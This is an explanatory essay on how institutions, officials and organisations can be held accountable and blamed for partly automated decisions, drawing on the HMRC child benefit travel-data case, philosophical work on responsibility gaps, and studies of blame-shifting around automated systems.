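# Accountability of Institutions for Partly Automated Decisions

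## What does it mean to hold an institution accountable for a partly automated decision?

Governments, employers, insurers and online platforms now make many partly automated decisions about people. Software checks records, scores a risk, ranks applicants or recommends a refusal, and employees do the rest. The institution is the public or private body that makes the decision in its own name. Accountability concerns to whom the institution must explain the decision afterwards, who may judge it, and what follows if the decision was wrong. The subject belongs to public administration and law as much as to moral philosophy, and it predates artificial intelligence. Public bodies used computers to calculate payments long before they used models trained on past cases.

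### One stopped benefit

Sharna Vincent and her family booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but stayed home because of a serious illness. Two years later, she received a letter about the trip, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. The letter came from a programme at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays child benefit. HMRC was comparing its benefit records with international travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. A match produced a flag, an output that singles out a person for investigation or some other burden. When HMRC opened an enquiry, it immediately stopped the payment and gave the parent a month to prove that they lived in the UK.

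Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 such enquiries. It later confirmed 59% of the claimants as eligible, about 14,000 people, and 38% as ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the body that audits public spending for Parliament. A good many people had a part in those 14,000 mistakes:

- Parliament passed the Digital Economy Act, which let HMRC use the travel data, and the child benefit legislation, which gives HMRC discretion to act when a claimant's eligibility is in question.
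- Two departments under ministers stood behind the programme. The Cabinet Office approved a pilot in January 2024, and the Treasury later paid for extra staff.
- Airlines supplied the passenger details. These record who intended to fly, including people who then cancelled.
- The Home Office matched the passenger details against the benefit records. Between the pilot and the full rollout its search window grew from 12 months to five years, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.
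- HMRC's operations and policy staff, at a workshop in May 2025, took away an opening check of payroll records that had cleared 12% of matches in the pilot. Experienced staff were not available, and the check was too hard for the temporary workers who replaced them.
- Reviewers, the employees who see a system's output and can let it stand or override it, suspended the payments.

Where an institution buys its system, the list also includes a vendor, the company that built or supplied it.

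HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. But its own internal audit found that it had never appointed a single senior official to take charge of the programme.

### How much of a decision software can take over

Software's share in a decision varies a great deal. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an Australian parliamentary inquiry report on AI, lists programs that gather facts, guide an official through the relevant law, recommend an outcome or make the decision. Engineers have long ranked such designs by level of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978, and PetroWiki, an encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, gives a revised version. At one level, the computer chooses an action and performs it if a person approves, while at the next level up it performs the action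 unless a person disapproves. The same employee may sit at the same screen in both cases. But if the action would take money from a claimant, and the employee is off sick or has 400 files waiting, the claimant keeps his money under the first design and loses it under the second.

A ladder of automation levels does not show which part of the work the software does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different extent. HMRC had automated much of the analysis and left suspensions to people. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also objects that the ladder implies more automation always means less human control, whereas a surgical robot is highly automated and lets the surgeon cut more precisely. But the surgeon can see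 the patient, while a benefits reviewer with a name and a flag has much less information to exercise control with, unless somebody designs the job to give her more.

HMRC eventually changed its default. Since March 2026, it has given flagged parents a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments. Software still flags parents, but HMRC now bears the cost of continuing to pay while the facts are unclear.

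Institutions often defend a system by saying that it makes no decisions. From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and it maintained that the tool only allocated applications. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, does not accept this defence. Applicants at a higher risk level faced closer scrutiny, and those of certain nationalities waited longer and were refused more often. Sorting applications can therefore change who gets a visa. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of visa triage in Canada, finds in earlier research that such systems often shift discretion to other people and other stages without removing it. In the child benefit case, some of the discretion moved to whoever decided that twelve weeks' absence should count as a match.

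Anyone could apply that twelve-week threshold with a calendar, whereas a learned model derives its own rules from past cases. Both raise the same initial questions about accountability: who chose the rule or the training data, whether the records are true, what happens to a person while someone checks, and who can correct a mistake. Learned models make some of these questions harder to answer, but even a simple payment calculator with a wrong formula can underpay everyone it covers.

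### Accountability as a relation

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good in government, so Mark Bovens proposed a narrower definition. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this accountability as a mechanism and distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue, the quality we praise in an official who behaves openly and fairly. An institution that has the virtue without the mechanism behaves well only for as long as it chooses to.

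The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, an ombudsman, a professional tribunal or, more loosely, the public. HMRC faced several of these. Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee raised concerns in the autumn of 2025, and in November HMRC's Accounting Officer wrote to the committee's chair to acknowledge the effect on claimants and set out changes. The National Audit Office examined documents, asked questions and published a judgment. HMRC apologised, restarted payments and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, or about £63 each. These consequences were mild, but Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he counts informal ones such as bad publicity. He words the condition loosely because many ombudsmen get wrongs corrected without the power to punish anybody.

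Transparency, participation and control are related to accountability but fall outside the definition. Transparency helps a forum but does not create one. HMRC could have published its matching rule online without having to answer to anyone. Consulting claimants in advance would have been participation, because accountability applies only after the conduct. Control is broader than accountability, since a minister can order an agency to act without asking it to justify anything.

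Recent work on algorithms still starts from Bovens. *Accountability Capture* (2025) uses his model to study record-keeping, and *LAAF* (2026), which covers applications of large language models, adds the standards of judgment as a separate element. The addition is useful because forums apply different standards to the same conduct. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect a fraud programme to save £3 for every £1 spent, and HMRC estimated that this one would save £14, well above that standard. But its 14-page letter, with more than 70 questions, fell short of the simplicity promised in HMRC's own Customer Charter.

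A forum also has to decide whom to call to account. When many people each contributed a little to a decision, finding the responsible individual may be impossible (the problem of many hands), and Bovens notes that courts and auditors often turn to the organisation itself. The organisation has legal standing and money, and it still exists after the officials concerned have left.

All this matters more where people cannot leave. A parent who distrusts HMRC cannot claim child benefit elsewhere, and nobody can choose who decides their visa application or tax assessment. People have more choice with private bodies, but it is still limited. A rejected applicant can try another employer, which helps little if that employer screens with the same software. A driver can change insurer at renewal, but he must still claim for last week's accident from the insurer he already has. A seller who leaves a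 platform loses her reviews and customers. People also need to know that something is wrong before they can decide to leave, and the Home Office used its visa tool for about five years before the public learned of it. Even good information may not be enough. British and Dutch school inspectorates published detailed reports on individual schools, and Bovens saw little evidence that many parents acted on them, although head teachers felt more obliged to account for themselves.

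### Cause, blame, duty and liability

People also sometimes say "responsible" to mean that something was a cause, which is different from being accountable. An airline that listed a passenger who never boarded helped to cause a stopped payment, and so did the matching program, but that alone was not wrongdoing. The airline sent the details that the Immigration Act 1971 requires it to send.

Moral blame requires more, since on the usual view a person deserves it only if she could have acted otherwise and knew, or should have known, what might follow. A temporary worker who followed HMRC's guidance is a poor candidate for blame. The staff who removed the payroll check are better candidates because the pilot had shown how many people the check cleared, though they may not have foreseen how many would suffer. When blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions, philosophers call this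 a responsibility gap.

Other duties come with a post, whoever holds it. An Accounting Officer must answer for a department's spending, including decisions that somebody else made. HMRC appointed no senior owner for the travel-data programme, so nobody had the similar duty that would have come with that post.

Legal liability depends on what a court can order, and it can differ from everything described above. The law sometimes makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake when the employer did nothing wrong. It can also leave a person without compensation for careless treatment that a statute allowed.

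Accountability does not require knowing who caused the harm or whether anybody deserves blame. A committee can summon an institution before either is known, and the committee's questions are often how people find out. An institution can also owe an account of a decision that turns out to have been right.

### Where software gets in the way

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) divides the process that Bovens describes into information, explanation and consequences, and examines how algorithms can obstruct each. She focuses on learned models whose output a public official uses.

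The information needed to judge a partly automated decision can be unavailable or too hard to understand for several reasons. Even the engineers who built a deep neural network may be unable to say which parts of the input it relied on. A far simpler model can be just as hard to examine if the vendor treats it as a trade secret. An official with full access may still be unable to follow how hundreds of variables interact. Busuioc's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend and that American courts use in bail and sentencing. The vendor did not disclose its method, so journalists at ProPublica had to compare the scores with what defendants later did. They reported a bias against black defendants. The vendor disputes their conclusion and defends a different measure of fairness.

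Explaining a partly automated decision means explaining both why the software produced its output and what the official did with it. An official may follow the software despite contrary evidence (automation bias), so an account of the model alone would leave out her part in the decision. The model is also difficult to explain. Engineers have written programs that explain opaque models, but these give approximations and may rely on different variables from the model itself. Busuioc would rather have public bodies use models simple enough to understand directly. She cites research in which models with two or three variables predicted as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

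Failures at the first two stages make it harder to impose consequences. Someone who cannot learn why she was refused will struggle to show that the refusal was wrong, and the institution misses a complaint that might have warned it of a fault. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no breach of due process where a trial judge had referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing a defendant to six years in prison, although neither the judge nor the defendant knew how the program had calculated the score.

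Busuioc argues that managers should buy only systems their staff can understand and should have them tested, and that officials who rely on a system's output remain responsible for the decision. The argument is convincing for managers, because they choose the system. It is harsher on the officials who review the output, since Busuioc herself warns that a person who cannot see how the system works becomes a "hollow check".

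The child benefit case also suggests that her list of obstacles is incomplete. The matching rule was readable, but HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how many parents had received the 14-page letter or how long it took on average to restart a payment. It had measured the losses it prevented but had no direct measure of what claimants went through. A simpler model would not have helped, because the missing information was about HMRC's own work.

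### An invented agency

One set of invented figures makes it easier to compare the effects of checks, appeals and penalties. A benefits agency screens 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
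| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

The 49,500 flags on honest claimants are false flags, so only 8,000 of the 57,500 flags, or about 14%, are correct. An honest claimant has only a 1 in 20 chance of being flagged, but roughly six out of seven flagged claimants are honest. This is because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small percentage of the honest group contains more people than a large percentage of the fraudulent group.

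A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 95% accurate, since it classifies 948,500 claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 6% of claims were fraudulent, about half of the system's flags would be right. With fraud still at 1%, the agency would have to cut its false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.8% to reach the same share.

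The results of HMRC's pilot were close to that last version. HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries from a random sample of 200,000 claimants and judged 61% of the people it investigated ineligible, or about 1.1% of the sample. It therefore stopped payments to about 1,400 eligible people, or 0.7% of those eligible. The real error may have been somewhat larger, because HMRC also ended payments to parents who did not reply, some of whom may have been entitled to the money.

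The invented agency must decide separately how to act on a flag. If it stops payment on the flag alone, it catches 8,000 fraudulent claims, but 49,500 honest claimants lose their money. If it has staff review the flagged claims first, the system is useful because they read 57,500 files instead of a million, and about 1 in 7 of those files is fraudulent, compared with 1 in 100 of all claims.

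## Who is morally responsible when no one person decided?

One of the invented agency's 49,500 false flags is for a woman called Ruth. She works shifts in a warehouse, and the hours she declared changed three times last winter. The agency's model, which a vendor trained on past cases, flags her because that pattern was common among people who had committed fraud. A reviewer spends four minutes on her file, finds nothing to rule fraud out and stops her payment. Six weeks later the agency works out that Ruth had declared everything correctly, but by then she is behind with her rent.

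It is hard to say whom she should be angry with. The vendor's engineers have never heard of her, the deputy director who approved the model and chose its threshold has never seen her file, and the reviewer followed the guidance.

### The usual conditions for blame

Philosophers disagree widely about blame, but most accounts share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have helped to cause the outcome and had some control over it, must have been able to know what might follow, and must have been free to act differently. Coercion excuses people, and heavy pressure usually excuses them in part.

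Splitting a decision between several people and a program weakens all three. Nobody at the agency controls everything that happened to Ruth. The deputy director can move the threshold but does not decide files, and the reviewer who decides files cannot move it. Tracing the causes may not help much. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, massively overdosed six people in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who studied the accidents, found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up on accident reports. Any one of these alone might have killed nobody, and Leveson and Turner thought it was hard to blame a single person.

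The people involved also know different things. The deputy director may know that six out of seven flagged claimants are honest without knowing what six weeks without benefit does to someone like Ruth. The reviewer hears from such people every day, but nobody has told him the six-in-seven figure. What a person should have known also changes as people gain experience with a technology. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and was surprised by how fast it spread. His surprise excuses him more than it would excuse someone who did the same today.

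As for freedom, nobody forces the reviewer to stop Ruth's payment. But suppose he has a daily quota and a temporary contract, and must write a justification when he overrides a flag but not when he confirms one. Most people would blame him less than a colleague with time to spare, and would want an explanation from whoever set the quota.

### Many hands and three other barriers

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever sits at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the whole group, because he thought both distort responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official caused and whether she acted freely and knowingly.

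*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) later showed that this approach can identify more responsible people than one might expect. The result depends largely on how investigators describe the outcome. They may find nobody who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but several people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse in organisations than it sounds. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen which team would cut a corner, because some faults are so common that any competent official should expect them. By that standard, the deputy director cannot excuse herself by saying she never imagined that hurried reviewers would confirm bad flags.

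Even so, Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more harm than its members are together to blame for. He proposes appointing people to watch over the organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. He admits the irony of adding more people. Such an appointment would have filled a gap at HMRC, whose travel-data programme had no senior owner, but it does nothing for people harmed before it is made.

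Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, made many hands one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society in 1996. She took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that people deserve blame for harm they cause through faulty action, and asked how computers make either the cause or the fault hard to see. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, with Nissenbaum as a co-author, brought the barriers up to date for machine learning:

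- Many hands hide the cause. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, its teams build on other people's code, its programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault as well. Developers now also adapt models that other companies have trained, which many hands produced in their turn.
- "Bugs" hide the fault. If everyone accepts that software errors are inevitable, nobody seems to have done anything wrong by making one.
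- The computer becomes a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing.
- Owners avoid liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for the damage they do.

Machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more credible, because some error is unavoidable in a statistical model. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, the developers can say that it is performing as promised. Ruth's vendor could truthfully tell her that her flag falls within the advertised 5%. But a person chose to accept that 5%, and a stricter threshold would have flagged fewer honest people but missed more fraud.

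These barriers can change. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists treated discrimination by learned models as something developers ought to prevent, and built methods for preventing it, when they could have dismissed it as one more bug.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

On Nissenbaum's account the people who deserve blame exist but are hard to identify. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, argued that with machines that learn there may be nobody to identify. His argument runs roughly as follows:

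1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has that control while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
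4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted this wait. Society could avoid such gaps in responsibility by giving up learning machines, but Matthias thinks we depend on them too much. His premise about the machine is mostly unstated, but *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* states it explicitly as one of the assumptions behind the debate.

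Many of the machines that worry Matthias go on learning after their release, whereas Ruth's agency could train its model once, freeze it and test it on old cases. Matthias also considers having an expert check every output, but dismisses the idea because his example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, is for places with no expert. That reason does not apply to Ruth's agency, which employs reviewers, although a reviewer with four minutes may be a weak check.

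One of Matthias's footnotes has a deeper problem. He grants that a manufacturer may know, for instance, that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum, but he finds such statistics useless for assigning responsibility because they don't guarantee against errors. That seems wrong for a screening system. The deputy director could not have known that the model would flag Ruth, but with a decent test she would have known to expect about 49,500 people in Ruth's position. Officials who set speed limits can likewise estimate how many people will die on the roads but not which people, and we still think they can set the limits badly.

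### Replies to the gap

Several replies start from the decision to use the system. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) hold that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon that kills civilians, or a manager who puts an unpredictable car on public roads, is culpable for that choice because they should have known better. This reply denies premise 1 as Matthias uses it, because it does not require control over each output. Matthias partly anticipated the reply. He allows that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he calls that "a different point". For Ruth it is close to the whole point, because the deputy director is to blame for what followed if she skipped the tests, or if she knew the results and let reviewers spend four minutes on a file anyway.

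If she was careful, the same reply implies that Ruth's flag was a blameless mistake. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept that result. They argue that every such harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They therefore reject the conclusion that blame is sometimes appropriate even though there is nobody to blame. They think the concern should be whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

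Johannes Himmelreich, writing about autonomous weapons in 2019, argues against premise 3. He holds that a commander can control what a weapon does by being in command of it, much as she controls soldiers without moving their arms. He also defines a responsibility gap as arising only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Suppose a clerk had picked out Ruth by hand. If he had good evidence that her shift pattern pointed to fraud, few would blame him, so the machine leaves no gap. If he just assumed that warehouse workers cheat, people would blame him, so the machine could leave one. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, objects that the definition does not say which of these imagined people to use, and Ruth's case supports his objection.

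Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that new technology creates a responsibility gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of things. This challenges premise 4. Perhaps retraining or withdrawing the model that flagged Ruth would be a way of holding it to account. Doing so would help later claimants, but a model cannot owe Ruth the money for her rent.

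Königs does not rule out responsibility gaps, but he asks when they occur. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee or reduce its risks. The vehicle injures bystanders, and its unpredictability obviously does not excuse her. So a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and people who believe in gaps still have to give an example of careful conduct that would deserve blame with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one. Until they do, Königs sees little reason to infer that people lose responsibility when they lose control.

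Königs then questions the argument's unstated assumption that a gap would matter. On his account, careless people can always be blamed, so people need not fear that a gap would make everyone careless. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that a responsibility gap must matter, given what the words mean. Königs had already said that if a gap is a problem by definition, he would claim that there are no gaps, so the two seem to disagree about little of substance.

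A bigger difficulty in applying Königs to an agency is that his engineer designs, programs and operates the vehicle alone. He set the case up this way to avoid the problem of many hands, but at Ruth's agency the work is divided among many people. Its engineers might accept a 5% error rate because they expect reviewers to catch the mistakes, while its managers cut the time for review because the engineers reported 95% accuracy. Each group takes reasonable care over its own job, given what it has been told, but nobody has the job of checking how the two decisions fit together. This looks like a responsibility gap, and it would look like one even if the software were a list of rules.

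Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that systems that don't learn can produce responsibility gaps, as bureaucracies did before computers. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing independently of the others, whereas Matthias treats responsibility as one thing.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care over one part of the work |
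| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The reviewer cannot tell Ruth why the model chose her |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a forum | A parliamentary committee asks about the model, and the vendor pleads trade secrecy |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | The engineers regard accuracy as their job and claimants' rent as somebody else's |

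Closing one responsibility gap may leave the others open. A more explainable model would help the reviewer explain the decision to Ruth, but it wouldn't make the engineers care about her rent. Compensation would pay the rent without explaining the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the hope for a single technical or legal fix "solutionism".

### Blaming the agency

If everybody was careful but the agency as a whole was not, perhaps the agency is to blame. Peter French defended this kind of view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company has an "internal decision structure", made up of posts, their powers, and rules for telling when a decision counts as company policy. This structure turns individuals' actions into the company's actions, for reasons that may not be any individual's own. On this view, when the agency's board adopts a screening policy under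 its rules, the agency intends to screen claimants, even if half the board voted yes for reasons unrelated to screening.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) against the sceptical view that the agency's intention is always just shorthand for what its members decided. Suppose three of the agency's officers must approve the scheme that later flags Ruth. They agree that it should go ahead only if it is lawful, accurate enough and proportionate.

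| | Lawful? | Accurate enough? | Proportionate? | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each officer's are consistent. If the agency votes on the conditions one by one, each passes by two votes to one and the scheme goes ahead. If it asks each officer for an overall verdict, all three say no. This is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, on logically connected questions like these, no voting method can accept every consistent set of opinions, treat all voters and all questions alike, and guarantee complete and consistent group judgments.

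An agency that has to give reasons will want its decision to follow from its findings on the conditions. It then holds a view that none of its officers holds, so the view is its own in a fairly strong sense. List and Pettit think that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice with moral stakes, can judge those stakes from evidence, and can control which option it takes. Ruth's agency qualifies, since it could have measured the false flags and could have declined to launch. Pettit also argues, on practical grounds, that if groups were exempt, people could arrange for a group to do harm for which nobody was responsible.

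He has described cases in which a group is responsible and no member is, which he calls a "problem of no hands". In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) use his phrase but think such conclusions are drawn too quickly. They seem to be right about the three officers, because all three can see the votes. Each knows that a scheme she thinks unacceptable is about to start, and could ask for a vote on the whole or refuse to sign. But suppose that an official judges the scheme proportionate one year and later retires, a lawyer approves it the next March, and a statistician tests it that June. None of them ever sees the full table. HMRC's programme developed more like this, piece by piece and in several departments.

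Many people still feel that an organisation cannot be guilty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote a version of an old joke that it has "no soul to blame and no body to kick". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* treats as central the problem of how to blame a group without being unjust to members who did nothing. Thompson adds that if we hold only the organisation responsible, we either condemn all its members equally or excuse them all. He criticises the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks on these grounds. It declined to judge individuals and reported that "information was not shared", so readers could not tell whose job needed to change.

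List and Pettit can reply that responsibility requires an ability to respond to reasons, and that an agency has this ability even though it feels nothing. It can admit that it treated Ruth wrongly, change its rules and repay her. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks that blame is a kind of resentment and makes sense only towards something that can feel it. The worry about sheltering individuals has a better answer, because people can blame the agency and still blame its staff. The agency can owe Ruth an apology while an inquiry asks who cut the review time. Thompson accepts sanctions against organisations and says that he objects to holding only the organisation responsible.

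### Meaningful human control

All these views are about finding someone to blame after the harm. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed designing systems so that someone can be blamed. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later applied to the four gaps.

Tracking requires that the people, software and rules, taken together, respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the facts of the case. The program does not have to understand the reasons, since a person can do that. In Ruth's case, the relevant fact is her employer's shift rota, which explains her changing hours. If the reviewer can see the rota or telephone her, the agency can respond to that fact. If his screen shows only a score and the guidance forbids contact before a suspension,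 the agency fails the tracking condition, however good its model is.

Tracing requires that for every relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system passes two tests. That person must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, and must both understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it and be able to live up to that role. The reviewer fails if nobody has told him how often flags are wrong. The deputy director passes if she knows the rate, accepts that she will answer for it and has the authority to change it, not just the title.

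Control in this sense differs from having a person at the controls. An Uber test car had a human operator on board when it hit a pedestrian in automated mode. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process that followed for taking a narrow view of who was in control. Tracking and tracing would also direct attention to the company and the regulators. Ruth's reviewer is in much the same position as the operator. *Find the Gap* makes the related point that people inside automated systems seldom hold roles in which those they harm can make them answer for it.

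Under the two conditions, some gaps in responsibility are themselves someone's fault. If nobody at the agency could fairly answer for Ruth's flag, whoever organised the work that way did something wrong. Finding out who that was may again mean examining the roles of many people, though probably fewer than before, because fewer people organise the work than do it. An agency could meet both conditions and still stop the payments of some honest people, because careful reviewers with the right information sometimes get things wrong.

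### Taking responsibility without fault

Suppose the agency did everything well. It tested the model, gave reviewers time and put a competent official in charge, but Ruth still lost six weeks of benefit. Most of the views above imply that she was simply unlucky.

But someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. Königs calls this duty moral liability for damages, and doubts that it is always unjust to require payment from people who are not to blame. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for a range of harms that many people jointly cause. This shifts the loss from the victims to those best placed to prevent it. The case for strict liability is especially strong when an agency screens people for the public's benefit and knows beforehand that some honest claimants will be harmed. Suppose every false flag stops a payment and costs the claimant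 £100 in late fees and borrowing. Unless the agency compensates them, one honest claimant in 20 bears that loss. Compensating them all would cost £4.95 million, or £4.95 for each claim screened.

Ruth may want an explanation as well as money. Kiener (2022) argues that even where there is a real gap in responsibility, people can bridge it by choosing to take responsibility, including after the harm. They then have a duty to explain and justify what happened, called answerability, without admitting fault. Taking responsibility works somewhat like consent, in that saying the words changes what people owe each other. The head of the agency could tell Ruth that the agency takes responsibility for flagging her, and would then owe her an explanation even though nobody had been careless.

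Taking responsibility can become what Thompson describes as a familiar ritual, in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences and brings the search for other responsible people to an early end. An agency that takes responsibility for Ruth's flag should therefore compensate her and let the inquiry continue. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that liability without fault may also distract people from their duty to prevent harm, especially in organisations that can easily afford to pay.

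Compensation can also give the agency a financial reason to improve. If it pays £100 for every false flag, cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 4% spares 9,900 honest claimants and saves the agency £990,000. If it pays only when it was careless, it has no financial reason to improve once it has taken reasonable care.

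## Does automation shift blame?

People will probably blame somebody for Ruth's stopped payment, and they may blame the wrong person. Some researchers expect them to blame the reviewer, although he has little control over the system. Others expect the managers who chose the system to use it to avoid blame. Both could happen at once, since people may blame the reviewer instead of the managers.

### The nearest human

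In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing some of the force of a crash.

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But they had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that clogged that night. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described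 problems throughout the plant's organisation, yet wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback from the plane's systems, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not on this plane. Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. They treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the plane still crashes, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

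Her third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's setup had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She may have been streaming a television programme at the time, so the case is not a clear example of a person taking the blame for a machine.

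Elish chose accidents in which people blamed the operators, so her cases cannot show how often this happens. She offers the Therac-25 radiation machine as a counterexample. Its overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. She therefore expects crumple zones mainly soon after a highly publicised accident, and where the operator could see that something was wrong. Wrongly stopped benefits seldom make the news, and Ruth's reviewer saw nothing wrong.

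### Hiding behind the system

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argues that people blame an official when they think a harm was avoidable and the official was responsible for it, so officials try to change one or both of these perceptions. They may offer excuses or play down the harm. They may delegate the work, so that somebody else is formally in charge when it goes wrong. Or they may adopt procedures that leave little to anyone's judgment, so that an official who gets a case wrong can say she followed the protocol.

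A screening system can help people at every level avoid blame. The minister can point to the agency, the agency to the vendor and the reviewer to the score. But institutions also avoid blame by playing down the software's role. HMRC may have had legal reasons for denying that it used automated decision-making, but the denial also makes the stopped payments look like the work of junior staff. Leaders who avoid blame this way can therefore turn junior staff into a crumple zone, absorbing blame for the system's failures.

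Elish and Hood broadly agree that senior people can escape blame. It is unclear whether software increases or reduces the blame that reviewers face. They might be excused for following a score, or their power to override it might make every mistake look like their own.

### Outrage at algorithms

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, most of them about hiring. In the central one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first screening stage had systematically given them low ratings. Some read that an algorithm did the screening, and others that a human specialist did it. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations, which is between small and medium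 by the usual convention. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this statistically accounted for the difference.

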